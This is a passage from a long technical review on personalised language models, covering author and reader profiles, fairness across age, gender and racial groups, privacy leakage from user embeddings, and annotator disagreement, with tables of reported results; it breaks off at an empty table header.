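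Someone with no earlier posts starts from an average state, which the researchers computed from the messages of more than 500 people. If most of those people belong to the majority, that state will fit a new user from a small group poorly.

For people who weren't in the training data, HaRT had a perplexity of 26.1, compared with 48.5 for a GPT-2 trained on the same posts. Some of that improvement may come from HaRT having more text to use, since the GPT-2 learned from single messages. HaRT also raised F1 from 68.6 to 71.1 on stance detection and from 76.8 to 78.3 on sentiment.

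HaRT kept most of those gains without any author history, scoring 70.8 on stance and 77.7 on sentiment. Training a model on texts grouped by author apparently makes it a better generic model, which helps new users but isn't a gain from their profiles. The average may also understate how much a history helps people who have one. *Addressing the Ecological Fallacy in Larger LMs with Human Context* (Soni, Kunjadiya and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least half the authors in the same stance data contributed only one tweet.

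### Younger and older writers

In 2024, Soni and colleagues compared HaRT with models that had learned about groups. One was the version of BERT that Hung and colleagues trained to predict authors' ages. Two others combined both approaches by training HaRT to predict either a person's age or their openness to new ideas from the user state. The table gives each model's F1 score for sorting customer reviews by topic.

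| Model | Under 35 | Over 45 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, no author context | 69.8 | 65.4 | 4.3 |
| HaRT, individual context | 69.8 | 65.7 | 4.2 |
| HaRT with age training | 69.2 | 64.5 | 4.7 |
| HaRT with openness training | 66.5 | 64.8 | 1.7 |
| BERT, same blogs without age labels | 68.4 | 64.6 | 3.8 |
| BERT with age training | 69.3 | 65.0 | 4.3 |

Individual context alone barely changed the results. Age training improved BERT's results more on younger people's reviews than on older people's, so the gap between the two groups grew by half a point. HaRT with openness training had by far the smallest gap, but only because its score for younger people dropped by more than three points.

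The reviews came without user names or histories, so no model had a profile of the reviewer. The scores therefore measure how training with author information changes a model for everyone, but not what a profile adds for a particular writer.

Soni and colleagues did use histories when they estimated people's ages from their Facebook posts. On this task, adding age training to individual context cut the mean error disparity from 0.215 to 0.181. They calculated that disparity from the correlation between estimated and real age within each group. The squared errors in the paper's appendix show a different pattern.

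| Age | Users | Correlation, HaRT | Correlation, with age training | Squared error, HaRT | Squared error, with age training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 18 | 1,113 | 0.223 | 0.394 | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| 18 to 21 | 1,387 | 0.230 | 0.278 | 6.5 | 4.0 |
| 21 to 30 | 1,557 | 0.512 | 0.531 | 17.8 | 12.6 |
| 30 to 45 | 695 | 0.485 | 0.530 | 48.6 | 39.8 |
| Over 45 | 248 | 0.106 | 0.205 | 114.9 | 121.7 |

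Squared error fell for every age group except people over 45, who were the smallest group and already had the largest errors. Their typical error, the square root of the figure in the table, rose from 10.7 to 11.0 years, while the typical error for people under 18 fell from 2.0 to 1.6 years. With openness training instead, the typical error for people over 45 rose to 11.6 years.

Both measures are correct. Correlation shows whether a model ranks a 60-year-old above a 50-year-old, and it can improve even if the model estimates their ages as 45 and 40. The disparity calculated from squared errors is 52.8 for HaRT and 54.8 with age training, so the gap widened by this measure. A study can therefore report a smaller disparity even when the estimates for its worst-served group get worse.

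For estimates of openness, the disparity was 0.075 with individual context. It rose to 0.090 with extra training on age and fell to 0.072 with extra training on openness. Soni and colleagues do not report the disparity for GPT-2 without author context on either task. Their figures compare two kinds of personalised model, so they do not show whether personalisation itself widened the gap.

Better age estimates also may not benefit the writer, because someone who has chosen not to state their age may prefer a model that estimates it poorly.

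### Group membership in an individual profile

Learning from a person's own writing avoids stereotypes only if the resulting profile doesn't just encode the person's group in another form. According to the HaRT paper, the model receives no personal attributes in its main training, so its parameters don't directly encode them. But after a little further training, age estimates based on its user states correlated at 0.868 with people's real ages. Ordinary GPT-2 reached 0.839 from the same people's messages, so most of the information about age was already in the writing.

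Soni, Kunjadiya and colleagues found the same in a larger model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. They first put an author's earlier texts before the text to be classified. They did not train the model to use these earlier texts, and fitted only a simple classifier to the model's output. The table shows F1 for all tasks except age, for which it shows the correlation.

| Task | Text alone | With history, untrained | With history, trained to use it |
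|---|---|---|---|
| Film review rating | 58.0 | 55.1 | 58.5 |
| Business review rating | 66.0 | 63.4 | 66.8 |
| Book review rating | 59.9 | 57.8 | 61.9 |
| Electronics review rating | 59.1 | 57.6 | 60.9 |
| Stance | 64.3 | 63.0 | 67.1 |
| Sentiment | 62.0 | 61.4 | 62.9 |
| Author's occupation | 47.5 | 53.6 | 54.7 |
| Author's age | 0.826 | 0.853 | 0.858 |

In the last two rows, "text alone" means that the model read each of the author's texts separately. Adding the author's history made the model worse at all six tasks that concern what a text means, but better at predicting the author's occupation and age. Training on texts grouped by author reversed the losses and raised the occupation and age scores a little further. Developers can't assume that adding an author's old messages to a prompt will help a model interpret new text, although newer and larger models may do better than this one.

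Profiles made from other data also reveal group membership. *POLAR* (2026) traces the use of user embeddings to predict demographic traits back to 2016. In *Noisy Matrix Completion under Informative Missingness* (2026), embeddings fitted to people's preferences, without demographic data, predicted their gender and age. *From "Who Is This User?" to "What Does This Purchase Mean?"* (2026) describes a bank that condenses customers' purchases into short descriptive tags, which evidently still reveal gender and age. Predicting gender gave a macro-F1 of 0.814 from the full purchase history and 0.794 from the tags, while the average error in estimating age rose only from 8.2 to 8.8 years.

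Telling a model to be discreet does not always stop others from inferring sensitive facts about the user. *InferPriv* (2026) tested whether recipients could infer such facts from messages written by personalised assistants. With a prompt that asked for privacy, GPT-6.1 Sol never stated a sensitive fact directly, but recipients still had a success rate of 21% on a measure that allows one guess per reply. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the rate was 13%.

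*User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes* (2026) offers a possible remedy by splitting a user embedding into separate patterns of behaviour with readable names, so that developers can find and delete a pattern that reveals a sensitive trait. But the method also makes such traits easier to look up for anyone who obtains the embeddings and some of the underlying histories. Deleting a pattern may also remove information that helps to interpret the text, as Xia and colleagues found when they tried to remove dialect.

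None of this proves that a classifier uses the group information it has. An author's profile can contain their age and still help mainly because it records how they use a word. To check, researchers would need to compare the model's output for people who have similar histories but belong to different groups.

### Mistaking one member of a group for another

Authorship attribution, the task of deciding which of several people wrote an anonymous text, offers some evidence about what a model relies on. To do this, the model has to build a profile of each person's style. Wyss and Overdorf (2025), in *(Un)Fair Mistakes on Social Media*, tested whether attribution works equally well for different groups. They collected Reddit users who had labelled themselves by native language, gender or year of birth, and trained a simple statistical classifier on about 5,000 words by each user. The classifier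 then assigned new comments of at least 128 words to one of 4, 8 or 16 candidates.

When the true author was among the candidates, Wyss and Overdorf found no significant difference in error rates between native and non-native speakers, between genders or between generations. The mix of people in the candidate set did not affect accuracy either. They note that failing to detect a difference doesn't prove there is none.

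They then removed the true author from the candidates, so every answer was wrong. Half the remaining candidates belonged to the author's group and half didn't. The classifier tended to choose someone from the author's group, whereas its errors should have split evenly if the profiles recorded only individual quirks. It assigned both women's and men's comments more often to someone of the same gender. With 16 candidates, it also favoured people of the author's generation. Non-native speakers' comments went mostly to other non-native speakers, and this tendency was stronger when those speakers shared a native language.

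People in the same group may also write about similar subjects, which could explain part of the result. Either way, group membership affected the errors even though the classifier had no group labels. Overall error rates could not have revealed this. A comparable situation arises when a personalised classifier handles a new user by drawing on data from people who write similarly. Those people will tend to belong to the user's own group, which helps if the user is typical of that group but causes errors otherwise.

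The equal error rates may depend on equal data, since Wyss and Overdorf trained on the same amount of text for each person and included only prolific users. *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) asked 11 language models who had written certain quotations, which tests what the models memorised in training. In ten of the models, accuracy was significantly highest for White authors, particularly White men.

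### When better accuracy leaves some authors worse off

Improving the profiles doesn't necessarily help every author. Ai, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Whodunit?*, added a second goal to the training of an attribution model. Besides naming the right author, the model had to give texts by the same person similar embeddings and texts by different people dissimilar ones. For each text *i*, the additional loss is:

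−log( Σ e^(*s*ᵢⱼ/0.1) over texts *j* by the same author / Σ e^(*s*ᵢₖ/0.1) over all texts *k* )

Here *s* is the similarity between two embeddings. If a text is compared with one text by the same author, at a similarity of 0.8, and one by someone else, at 0.6, the loss is 0.127. Lowering the second similarity to 0.2 reduces the loss to 0.0025, so training favours separating the two authors' texts.

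The table shows the effect on collections of posts by 10 and 50 bloggers. The variance measures how much accuracy differs between authors.

| Authors and base model | Accuracy | Variance between authors |
|---|---|---|
| 10, BERT | 60.4% → 66.3% | 0.155 → 0.177 |
| 10, DeBERTa | 69.1% → 69.7% | 0.197 → 0.200 |
| 50, BERT | 55.2% → 62.0% | 0.104 → 0.121 |
| 50, DeBERTa | 64.7% → 68.4% | 0.133 → 0.143 |

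Accuracy and variance rose together in every row, and variance rose only slightly where accuracy did. The results for pairs of similar authors show how this happened. The model correctly identified 2 of one blogger's 229 texts before the change and 209 after it. For a second blogger, who wrote much like the first, it went from 47 of 225 to none. Accuracy for the two together rose from 10.8% to 46.0%, so the change looks like a success on average.

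The two bloggers had written almost the same number of texts, so being in a minority doesn't explain why the second lost out. Ai and colleagues had no demographic labels and could not say whether the writers who lost out had anything in common. They warn that such errors could systematically affect authors with particular backgrounds.

Alipoormolabashi, Patel and Balasubramanian (2025), in *Quantifying Misattribution Unfairness in Authorship Attribution*, studied which authors a system wrongly links to a text. They had five models rank thousands of candidates for each set of texts and counted how often a person appeared in the top ten for texts by others. With one model, a Reddit user appeared there 39 times as often as expected by chance. The people most at risk were those whose embeddings were closest to the average of all authors. More accurate models weren't reliably fairer, and the least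 accurate of the five spread the risk most evenly.

Distinctive writers, by contrast, were generally easier to recognise from their own texts. If members of a minority write less like the average user, an individual profile may capture their style especially well, provided that they have written enough. That would weaken the concern that individual profiles mainly serve the majority, but it is a guess, because Alipoormolabashi and colleagues deliberately used no demographic information.

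### Authors with little history

Many of these experiments left out the people for whom personalisation is hardest. HaRT's training data excluded anyone with fewer than 50 posts or 1,000 words, and Wyss and Overdorf required at least 6,280 words from each person. Recent work on other personalised systems gives some idea of how well personalisation works for the people excluded.

Even a short history may help considerably. *PersonaFactor* (2026) varied the number of past items a model could use when answering a user's questions. Performance rose quickly with the first few items and then levelled off, sometimes dipping when further items were irrelevant. In *Learning Robust Personalized Prompts for LLM-Driven Sequential Recommendation* (2026), personalisation improved product suggestions even for users with three or fewer past interactions, but it improved them more for users with longer histories.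 Sui and colleagues found that their news classifier improved with a single past record. They attribute this gain to patterns the classifier had learned from other users, and one record was enough to select among them.

New users can also be better off with a system designed for them. In the podcast experiment, *A Unified Language Model for Large Scale Search, Recommendation, and Reasoning* compared its language model with an older system that used special information for people without a history. New users' results were 48% lower with the language model, partly because they lost a good fallback.

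Filling the gaps with other people's data brings back the problem of typical and untypical members. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) ask a new user a few questions and predict the remaining preferences from correlations in the population. For instance, people who want detailed explanations often want worked examples too. Asking is better than guessing from style alone, but someone with an unusual combination of preferences will still get a profile that fits other people. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) documents the risk of guessing from style. Six leading language models attributed texts to writers of the wrong age when tested on texts that break the usual link between formal language and age.

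These tests compare users by length of history rather than social group, but a group with more new users can gain less from personalisation. For example, personalisation might lower the error rate by 6 points for established users and 1 point for new ones, regardless of group. If 10% of group A's members and 40% of group B's are new, A gains 5.5 points on average and B gains 4.0. Groups that started with equal error rates would then differ by 1.5 points, even though the model treats their members identically. An audit that reports each group's gain separately for new and established users would reveal the cause, and show that B needs a better starting profile more than a different model.

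## Which readers gain when the model predicts each person's own judgement

A filter that hides offensive comments from its user has to predict how that user would react, so its profile describes the reader rather than the author. Developers train such models on labels from many annotators, who often disagree. For a long time, most researchers treated this disagreement as noise and settled it by majority vote. Perspectivism is the view that disagreement can also be informative, because two people can read the same comment carefully and still judge it differently.

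### What a majority vote discards

*Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (Bisharat, Skees and colleagues, 2026) studied 9,553 Instagram comments that at least three of five annotators considered cyberbullying. All five chose the same severity (mild, moderate or severe) for only 4.1% of them. The annotators worked from a rubric with examples, so vague instructions are an unlikely explanation for the disagreement. If three annotators choose "mild", one "moderate" and one "severe", the majority label is "mild", and a moderator who sees only that label can't tell that two people thought the comment was worse.

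Majority voting can erase a minority's judgement even when all its members agree. Suppose that 20% of annotators belong to a group that a certain remark insults, and that they all find it offensive while nobody else does. If five annotators chosen at random judge the remark, there is a 67% chance that at least one belongs to the group but only a 6% chance that at least three do, so the label will be "not offensive" 94% of the time. A model that learns not to flag such remarks will still do well in tests, because the test labels come from the same kind of vote. Plepi and colleagues cite research in which majority voting silenced older crowd workers in this way.

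One remedy that needs no profiles is to predict what share of annotators would choose each label. Bisharat and colleagues found that an existing model can do this fairly well after calibration, which adjusts its probabilities without retraining it. The standard method divides the model's scores for the labels by a constant. If the scores for "moderate" and "severe" are 3 and 0, the model gives "moderate" a probability of 95%. Dividing both scores by 3 lowers this to 73%, which better fits a comment that annotators disagree about.

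Bisharat and colleagues also tested this approach on EPIC, a collection of social media posts labelled for irony that records each annotator's gender. A model that predicted the share of annotators choosing each label matched both women's and men's judgements better than one trained on majority labels, but the gap between the two groups stayed the same. Because the model gives one answer per text, it can't predict that most women will find a joke ironic and most men won't unless it also has information about the reader.

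### How a model represents a reader

One early design gives each annotator a separate output layer on top of a shared text model. Xu and Jurgens point out that when there are thousands of annotators who have each labelled few texts, learning a list of numbers for each person works better than this. A simpler option is to place an identifier token, an invented word such as "user_1", before the text.

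These methods generally require the reader to appear in the training data. Profiles made from past behaviour, such as the averaged comments that Plepi and colleagues used, don't. Kocoń, Baran and colleagues (2023), in *Differential Dataset Cartography*, instead used texts that the person had already rated. Their method, HumAnn, finds the three most similar to the new text and computes a score:

reader score = (*s*₁*r*₁ + *s*₂*r*₂ + *s*₃*r*₃) / 3

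Here *s* is a past text's similarity to the new one, from 0 to 1, and *r* is the rating the reader gave the past text. Suppose the similarities are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and a rating of 1 means "offensive" and 0 means "harmless". A reader who found the first two texts offensive and the third harmless gets a score of 0.57, while a reader with the opposite ratings gets 0.23. The classifier then combines this score with the new text. It doesn't need retraining when a new reader joins, but the reader has to rate a few texts first, and those ratings may be of little use on a new topic.

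### Gains for readers the model already knows

Some of the largest reported gains come from a research group in Wrocław, Poland, that includes Jan Kocoń and Przemysław Kazienko. *Multi-Modal Personalized Hate Speech Analysis using Differential Dataset Cartography* (Kocoń, Baran and Kanclerz, 2023) compares a text-only model with three personalised ones on the Measuring Hate Speech collection, in which 7,912 people rated 39,565 social media comments. The table gives macro-F1 out of 100.

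| What people rated | Text only | One identifier token | Ten random tokens as identifier | Learned list of numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 52.9 | 57.2 | 57.8 | 59.9 |
| Insult | 42.6 | 44.3 | 44.7 | 46.9 |
| Violence | 41.6 | 49.1 | 49.6 | 51.1 |
| Humiliation | 40.9 | 43.7 | 44.0 | 45.0 |
| Sentiment | 58.1 | 59.2 | 58.8 | 61.3 |

The experiment covered only people who had rated at least 20 comments, and each person's ratings appeared in both the training and the test data. Judging by the average number of ratings per person, about 2,300 of the 7,912 annotators remained. The dataset records traits such as gender and education, but Kocoń and colleagues did not report results by group.

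In a comparison of individuals, the learned list of numbers mostly made the model more confident in the right label for people who gave similar ratings to everything. The model lost the most confidence for people whose ratings varied widely. This suggests that some of the gain came from learning people's rating habits. If someone rates almost every comment as harmless, a model can predict their next rating without using much of the comment's content.

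Woźniak, Koptyra and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment with larger models, adding a user number to the prompt during training. They used news comments that 427 people had labelled as hostile, condescending, sarcastic and so on. Macro-F1 rose from 38.6 to 59.4 for Flan-T5 and from 23.1 to 52.8 for Mistral 7B. Mistral's gain looks larger partly because the generic version it was compared with was weak. Another generic version, trained to write out the labels as text, scored 34.3.

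Profiles improved scores less for models without such training. When the prompt contained two comments with the reader's own labels, GPT-4's score rose from 24.9 to 30.6 on the news comments but didn't improve on a collection labelled for emotions (26.7 without examples, 26.6 with two). GPT-4 is old, and a current model might use the examples better. Woźniak and colleagues tested only annotators who appeared in the training data and gave no results by group.

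### Verdicts on other people's quarrels

Plepi and colleagues broke their results down by age and gender. They used 210,000 verdicts by 13,000 people from a Reddit forum where users describe a conflict and others judge whether the poster was "the asshole". The researchers compared five kinds of profile: a random sample of the person's comments placed before the text, an average of all their comments, a summary from a model trained to recognise authors, the person's links to others who judged the same posts, and an identifier.

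The table shows results for conflicts not in the training data. "Younger" and "older" mean under and over about 28 years old, and every column except macro-F1 shows accuracy.

| Profile | Everyone | Macro-F1 | Men | Women | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random past comments | 69.6 | 52.9 | 70.4 | 69.7 | 68.6 | 70.4 |
| Averaged past comments | 66.5 | 56.2 | 65.8 | 65.2 | 65.4 | 65.9 |
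| Author-recognition model | 68.4 | 56.1 | 68.3 | 67.1 | 68.0 | 68.1 |
| Links to other judges | 67.8 | 54.4 | 67.5 | 67.6 | 67.1 | 67.5 |
| Identifier | 66.7 | 55.0 | 66.0 | 66.3 | 66.2 | 66.6 |

Accuracy never differs by more than 2 points between men and women or between younger and older people, and Plepi and colleagues conclude that the models are relatively fair. However, a program that always answered "not the asshole", using no information about the person judging, would be right about 71% of these verdicts, more than any of the five methods. Its accuracy for women would be the share of women's verdicts that favoured the poster, so it would look fair too if women and men are about equally lenient.

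The models do better on macro-F1. A program that always gives the more common verdict would score about 42, and random guessing in proportion to the two verdicts' frequency would score about 50. The models score higher than both, so they have learned something. But Plepi and colleagues break down only accuracy by group, and on accuracy their models do worse than the program that always gives the same verdict.

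They also identified people's traits by searching for statements such as "I am a woman" or "[32F]", which left gender unknown for 58% of annotators and age unknown for 84%. Accuracy was often slightly higher for people whose traits were unknown. They had no generic model to compare against for this task, so their figures can't show whether any group gained from personalisation.

The same problem affects the finding that personalisation helps more when the people in conflict are close. With averaged comments, macro-F1 was 59.2 for disputes between colleagues or strangers and 65.7 for disputes within families, but family disputes may simply be easier to judge.

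Plepi and colleagues found much larger differences between individuals than between groups. Some of this is chance, since they included anyone with at least 10 test verdicts. If a model is right 70% of the time, its accuracy over 10 verdicts has a standard deviation of about 14 points.

### Readers the model has never met

A deployed filter mostly serves people who never labelled its training data. *PERSEVAL* (Lo, Casola and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests models on users who are separate from the annotators who supplied the training labels. In some versions of the test, the model has only the users' stated traits, while in others it also gets a few of their labels.

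The table gives F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1, for a fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019. In the last two columns, the training data included a few labels from the test users.

| Dataset | People | Text only | Traits | Traits and a few labels | Identifier and a few labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC (irony) | 74 | .555 | .542 | .550 | .534 |
| BREXIT (abuse) | 6 | .567 | .558 | .544 | .512 |
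| Measuring Hate Speech | 7,912 | .688 | .691 | .689 | .692 |
| MD-Agreement (offensiveness) | 819 | .665 | not available | not available | .665 |
| DICES (chatbot safety) | 123 | .340 | .400 | .420 | .434 |

Profiles lowered F1 on EPIC and BREXIT, barely changed it on two other datasets and raised it considerably on DICES, which contains only 350 conversations. When Lo and colleagues trained the model on the test conversations with other people's labels, the text-only score rose to .440, and the best profile reached only .457. The profiles may therefore have helped originally mostly by making up for a shortage of texts.

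Overall F1 can also hide losses because it gives most weight to people who labelled many texts. Lo and colleagues gave the language model Mixtral five tweets that each user had labelled, chosen for their similarity to the tweet in question. On MD-Agreement, F1 over all judgements barely changed, from .538 to .531. When they computed F1 for each user and averaged the results, which counts everyone equally, it fell from .495 to .398.

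People with few labels probably lost most, but F1 for a single user can be erratic. If someone marked only two tweets offensive, missing one cuts recall from 100% to 50%. The figures may also be unreliable, because another score for the same experiment, averaged over texts, is strangely high compared with the other results. The loss also depended on the model. With the same kind of profile, Llama 3.1 8B improved from .556 to .613 overall and from .515 to .535 per user. MD-Agreement contains no demographic data, so nobody can check whether the users who lost out belonged to particular groups.

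For the datasets that do include traits, Lo and colleagues averaged F1 over the groups in each category, such as all genders or all generations. These averages don't show the gaps between groups, but a large difference from the overall score still suggests a gap. When they told Llama the traits of the people in Measuring Hate Speech, F1 was .515 overall and between .512 and .522 when averaged over groups by generation, education, income or ideology, but only .419 when averaged over genders. Small groups count as much as large ones in that average, so the model probably did much worse on at least one small gender group than on everyone else. Lo and colleagues don't give the averages for the text-only model, which might have had the same problem.

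### Why group averages say little about individuals

Traits are the easiest profile to collect from a new reader, and groups of annotators do differ on average. But a difference between group averages doesn't necessarily help predict an individual's judgement, and assuming that it does is an ecological fallacy. Suppose that 65% of older people and 55% of younger people find a remark toxic, and that the two groups are the same size. Without knowing a reader's age, the best guess is "toxic", which is right 60% of the time. Knowing the reader's age doesn't change the best guess for either group, so accuracy stays at 60% even though the groups differ by 10 percentage points.

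Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested whether annotators' traits improve a model that already has their individual labels. They used 111,780 toxicity judgements by 5,002 Americans on 22,360 comments. Their basic model had an output layer for each annotator. A second version added a layer shared by everyone in the same group, such as all women. Because a bigger model can improve even if the added information is useless, a third version served as a control, with the same extra layers but people assigned to groups at random. The table shows macro-F1 for some of the groups.

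| Group | Individual layers only | With real groups | With random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68.0 | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| Women | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 |
| Non-binary people | 56.3 | 56.8 | 58.0 |
| Aged 18 to 24 | 59.4 | 60.4 | 60.5 |
| Aged 25 to 34 | 66.7 | 66.6 | 66.9 |

None of the differences between the models was statistically significant, and random groups often did slightly better than real ones. The scores for non-binary people come from only 23 annotators and varied by several points between runs. The difference of about 6 points between men and women doesn't necessarily reflect unfairness, because the two groups mostly judged different comments.

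The comments in this study covered toxicity in general. Orlikowski and colleagues expect group information to help more when the texts are about the annotators' own groups, as when gay annotators judge homophobic remarks. Combinations of traits might also matter more than single traits.

Two years later, in *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested a larger model, Llama 3 8B. They merged five datasets on intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, chatbot safety and sentiment, with 147,297 judgements by 2,614 people. They trained the model on the text alone, the text with the reader's age, gender, race and education, the text with an identifier for the reader, or the text with both, and averaged the results of 30 training runs.

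When the same people appeared in training and testing, traits improved macro-F1 on all five tasks. Identifiers improved it much more, and adding traits to an identifier made almost no difference. When the test contained only new people, both traits and identifiers gave at most a negligible gain over the text alone. An identifier can't help with someone who wasn't in the training data, but traits should have helped if the model had learned how they relate to judgements.

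The researchers suspected that the model was using traits to identify individuals. If only one annotator is a Black woman aged 60 to 69 with a graduate degree, those traits are enough to identify her. So they compared people with unique combinations of traits to people with the most common ones. Those with unique combinations gained the most, while those with common ones gained little or nothing.

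This can make an audit by group misleading. Members of a small group are more likely to have rare combinations of traits, so a test on known annotators may show that they gain the most from a demographic profile. A new member of the same group would gain almost nothing, because the model has learned about a few individuals, not about the group.

The evidence is mixed. An earlier study by Eve Fleisig, Rediet Abebe and Dan Klein found that traits improved predictions, while identifiers made them worse than predictions from the text alone. *When Does Demographic Information Help?* offers a partial explanation for such conflicts. It divided the Measuring Hate Speech data into training and test sets in 1,400 ways and found that traits helped most when annotators mostly agreed about the training texts and disagreed about the test texts. The measure was AUC, the chance (here in percent) that a model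 ranks a randomly chosen hateful item above a harmless one. In one favourable case, AUC was 64.7 with text alone, 64.5 with traits shuffled between people and 66.0 with the real traits. In an unfavourable case, it was 90.4 with or without traits.

The study then built a model that uses traits mainly when the text is unclear:

final score = text score + *α* × correction from traits

*α* = 1 / (1 + e^−((*u* − *τ*)/*T*))

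Here *u* is the text-only model's uncertainty, from 0 to 1, *τ* is the level at which traits start to matter, and *T* sets how sharply their effect increases. For example, with *τ* = 0.7 and *T* = 0.1, a text with an uncertainty of 0.9 gets 88% of the correction and one with an uncertainty of 0.4 gets 5%. Even so, the correction sometimes made predictions worse for comments that all annotators agreed on.

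In the best version of this model, AUC rose from 87.1 to 87.4 on Measuring Hate Speech and from 71.6 to 75.7 on a smaller offensiveness dataset. The study attributes the larger gain partly to greater disagreement in the smaller dataset. But only the offensiveness test included people who had also supplied training labels, so some of the larger gain could come from recognising individuals by their traits, as Orlikowski and colleagues found.

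### Asking a model to answer as a member of a group

Developers can also skip training and simply tell a language model to judge a text as, say, a Black woman would. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tried this with 23 open-weight models, which anyone can download. They compared the models' predictions with the judgements of real annotators on offensiveness, politeness and intimacy. Each rating was on a five-point scale, and the comparison used the whole spread of a group's answers:

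match = 1 − (|*F*₁ − *G*₁| + |*F*₂ − *G*₂| + |*F*₃ − *G*₃| + |*F*₄ − *G*₄|) / 4

*F*ₖ is the probability the model gives to the *k* lowest ratings together, and *G*ₖ is the share of the group who chose one of them. In one case, four women rated an angry comment about laws on women's bodies. Two chose "not offensive at all", one the middle rating and one "very offensive", so the values of *G* are 0.50, 0.50, 0.75 and 0.75. When Llama 3.1 70B was prompted to answer as a woman, the values of *F* were 0.84, 0.97, 0.99 and 1.00. The differences add up to 1.30, which gives a match of about 0.67. Without the profile the match was 0.64, so the profile helped slightly here.

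On average, profiles made almost no difference to models trained to follow instructions, the kind that most people use. But profiles improved the match for white annotators and for men, and worsened it for women, Asian annotators and especially Black annotators, whose match fell by 0.033. On offensiveness alone, the match fell by 0.074 for Black annotators and by 0.087 for Black women. Without profiles, these models already matched white annotators better than Black or Asian ones, so adding profiles widened the gap.

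The next table shows why. It compares how far each group's offensiveness ratings differed from the average, on a scale from 0 to 1, with how far the profile moved the models' ratings.

| Group | Real difference | Shift caused by the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |

The models amplified differences between groups. Black annotators found the comments more offensive than average, but the profile exaggerated this difference by about half. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, yet the models rated comments as clearly more offensive when answering as a woman.

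Profiles sometimes helped for reasons unrelated to the group. The models underestimated politeness for everybody, with an average rating of 0.38 against people's 0.58. Most profiles raised the ratings and so brought them closer to people's, but only 5 of the 11 profiles moved them in the direction the group actually differed. An audit that measured only gains would have missed these errors about how groups differ.

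By contrast, versions of the same models without instruction training matched readers in every racial and gender group better when given profiles. Occhipinti and colleagues therefore suspect that instruction training introduces the bias. The models had between 4 and 70 billion parameters, and the larger ones used profiles no better than the smaller ones. The experiment didn't include the leading commercial models, which are more capable.

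### Readers who disagree with most people

People with minority opinions need not belong to the same social group. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) looked for such people in 46 datasets, using 15 algorithms that predict a person's ratings from ratings alone or from ratings and text. None of the algorithms used demographics. For each annotator, the researchers measured how often others had rated the same texts differently. Across datasets and algorithms, predictions were worse for annotators who disagreed more with others.

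The finding concerns error, which can remain higher for dissenters even if they gain more from personalisation. Suppose that a generic model mispredicts 60% of a dissenter's judgements and 15% of a typical reader's, and that personalisation lowers these figures to 45% and 12%. The dissenter's error rate falls by five times as many percentage points but is still much higher. Some apparent dissenters may also have clicked at random, and no profile could predict their judgements.

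Lowmanstone and colleagues found no significant evidence that predictions were worse for people who had supplied fewer ratings. They suggest that sharing little data won't put people at a disadvantage, but every annotator in their study had at least one rating in the training data, so the result doesn't cover new users. In the Reddit data of Plepi and colleagues, accuracy rose somewhat with the number of a person's verdicts in the training data, with a correlation of about 0.2.

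A model can also learn a dissenting annotator's view but lose it when combining predictions. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined a model with a separate output layer for each annotator, trained on posts that annotators had labelled as hateful, offensive or neither. The model correctly classified 82.6% of the posts on which annotators agreed, but only 54.5% of those on which they disagreed. It averaged the outputs of all the layers to produce its final answer, so the majority's predictions can outweigh a minority's, much as in a majority vote. A personal filter could avoid this by using only the layer trained on its reader's labels, but a new reader has no such layer.

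## Whether author information gives abuse detectors context or prejudice

A filter for one person's feed can follow that person's taste, but a platform that removes comments for everyone needs another way to settle unclear cases, such as by considering who wrote the comment. Mishra, Yannakoudakis and Shutova (2021), in *Modeling Users and Online Communities for Abuse Detection*, give the example "Had an accident, women can't drive it seems!" A woman who has just dented her own car is probably joking at her own expense, but a man may well intend the same words as an insult. Here the author's gender provides context. But a detector can also become more accurate by treating everything a certain author posts as suspicious, which is closer to prejudice.

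### From a list of followers to an author profile

Much of the evidence comes from a dataset of about 16,900 tweets that Zeerak Waseem and Dirk Hovy published in 2016. They searched Twitter for slurs and for terms that often appeared in hateful tweets, then labelled about 12% of the results as racist, 20% as sexist and the rest as neither.

Mishra, Yannakoudakis and colleagues (2019), in *Author Profiling for Hate Speech Detection*, turned the social ties between the authors of these tweets into profiles. They drew a graph with a point for each of 1,836 authors and a line between two authors if either followed the other. A program called node2vec then sampled each author's surroundings by moving along the lines. It gave every author 200 numbers and adjusted them so that they predicted the sampled neighbours as well as possible:

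maximise: the sum over all authors *v* of log p(neighbours of *v* | numbers for *v*)

Authors with similar connections get similar numbers, as in Yang and Eisenstein's model. About 400 authors had no ties to anyone else in the collection, so each got a row of zeros.

This graph contains no words, but it is informative because of homophily, people's tendency to connect with others like them. Mishra and colleagues cite a map on which racist tweets about President Obama's re-election in 2012 clustered in certain parts of the United States. In the Waseem and Hovy collection, many of the 527 users who posted sexist tweets had close ties to one another.

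Contacts can also mislead a classifier. With these profiles, it labelled "Who is gonna win the peoples choice?", a tweet about a television cooking contest, as sexist because the author's contacts posted sexist tweets. To reduce such errors, Mishra, Del Tredici and colleagues (2019), in *Abusive Language Detection with Graph Convolutional Networks*, added every tweet to the graph and connected it to its author. A graph convolutional network then computed each profile from words as well as ties:

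profile of *v* = (Σ word list of *u* / √(*d*ᵤ*d*ᵥ)) × *W*

The sum covers author *v* and everything connected to *v*. A word list records which words appear in a tweet, or across all of an author's tweets. *d* is the number of connections a point has, counting the point itself, and *W* is a table of weights that the network learns from the labelled tweets. With these profiles, the classifier uses an author's own harmless tweets as well as their contacts, and it labelled the cooking tweet correctly.

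### What the profiles added

The table gives F1 scores out of 100 from the two studies.

| | Racist tweets | Sexist tweets |
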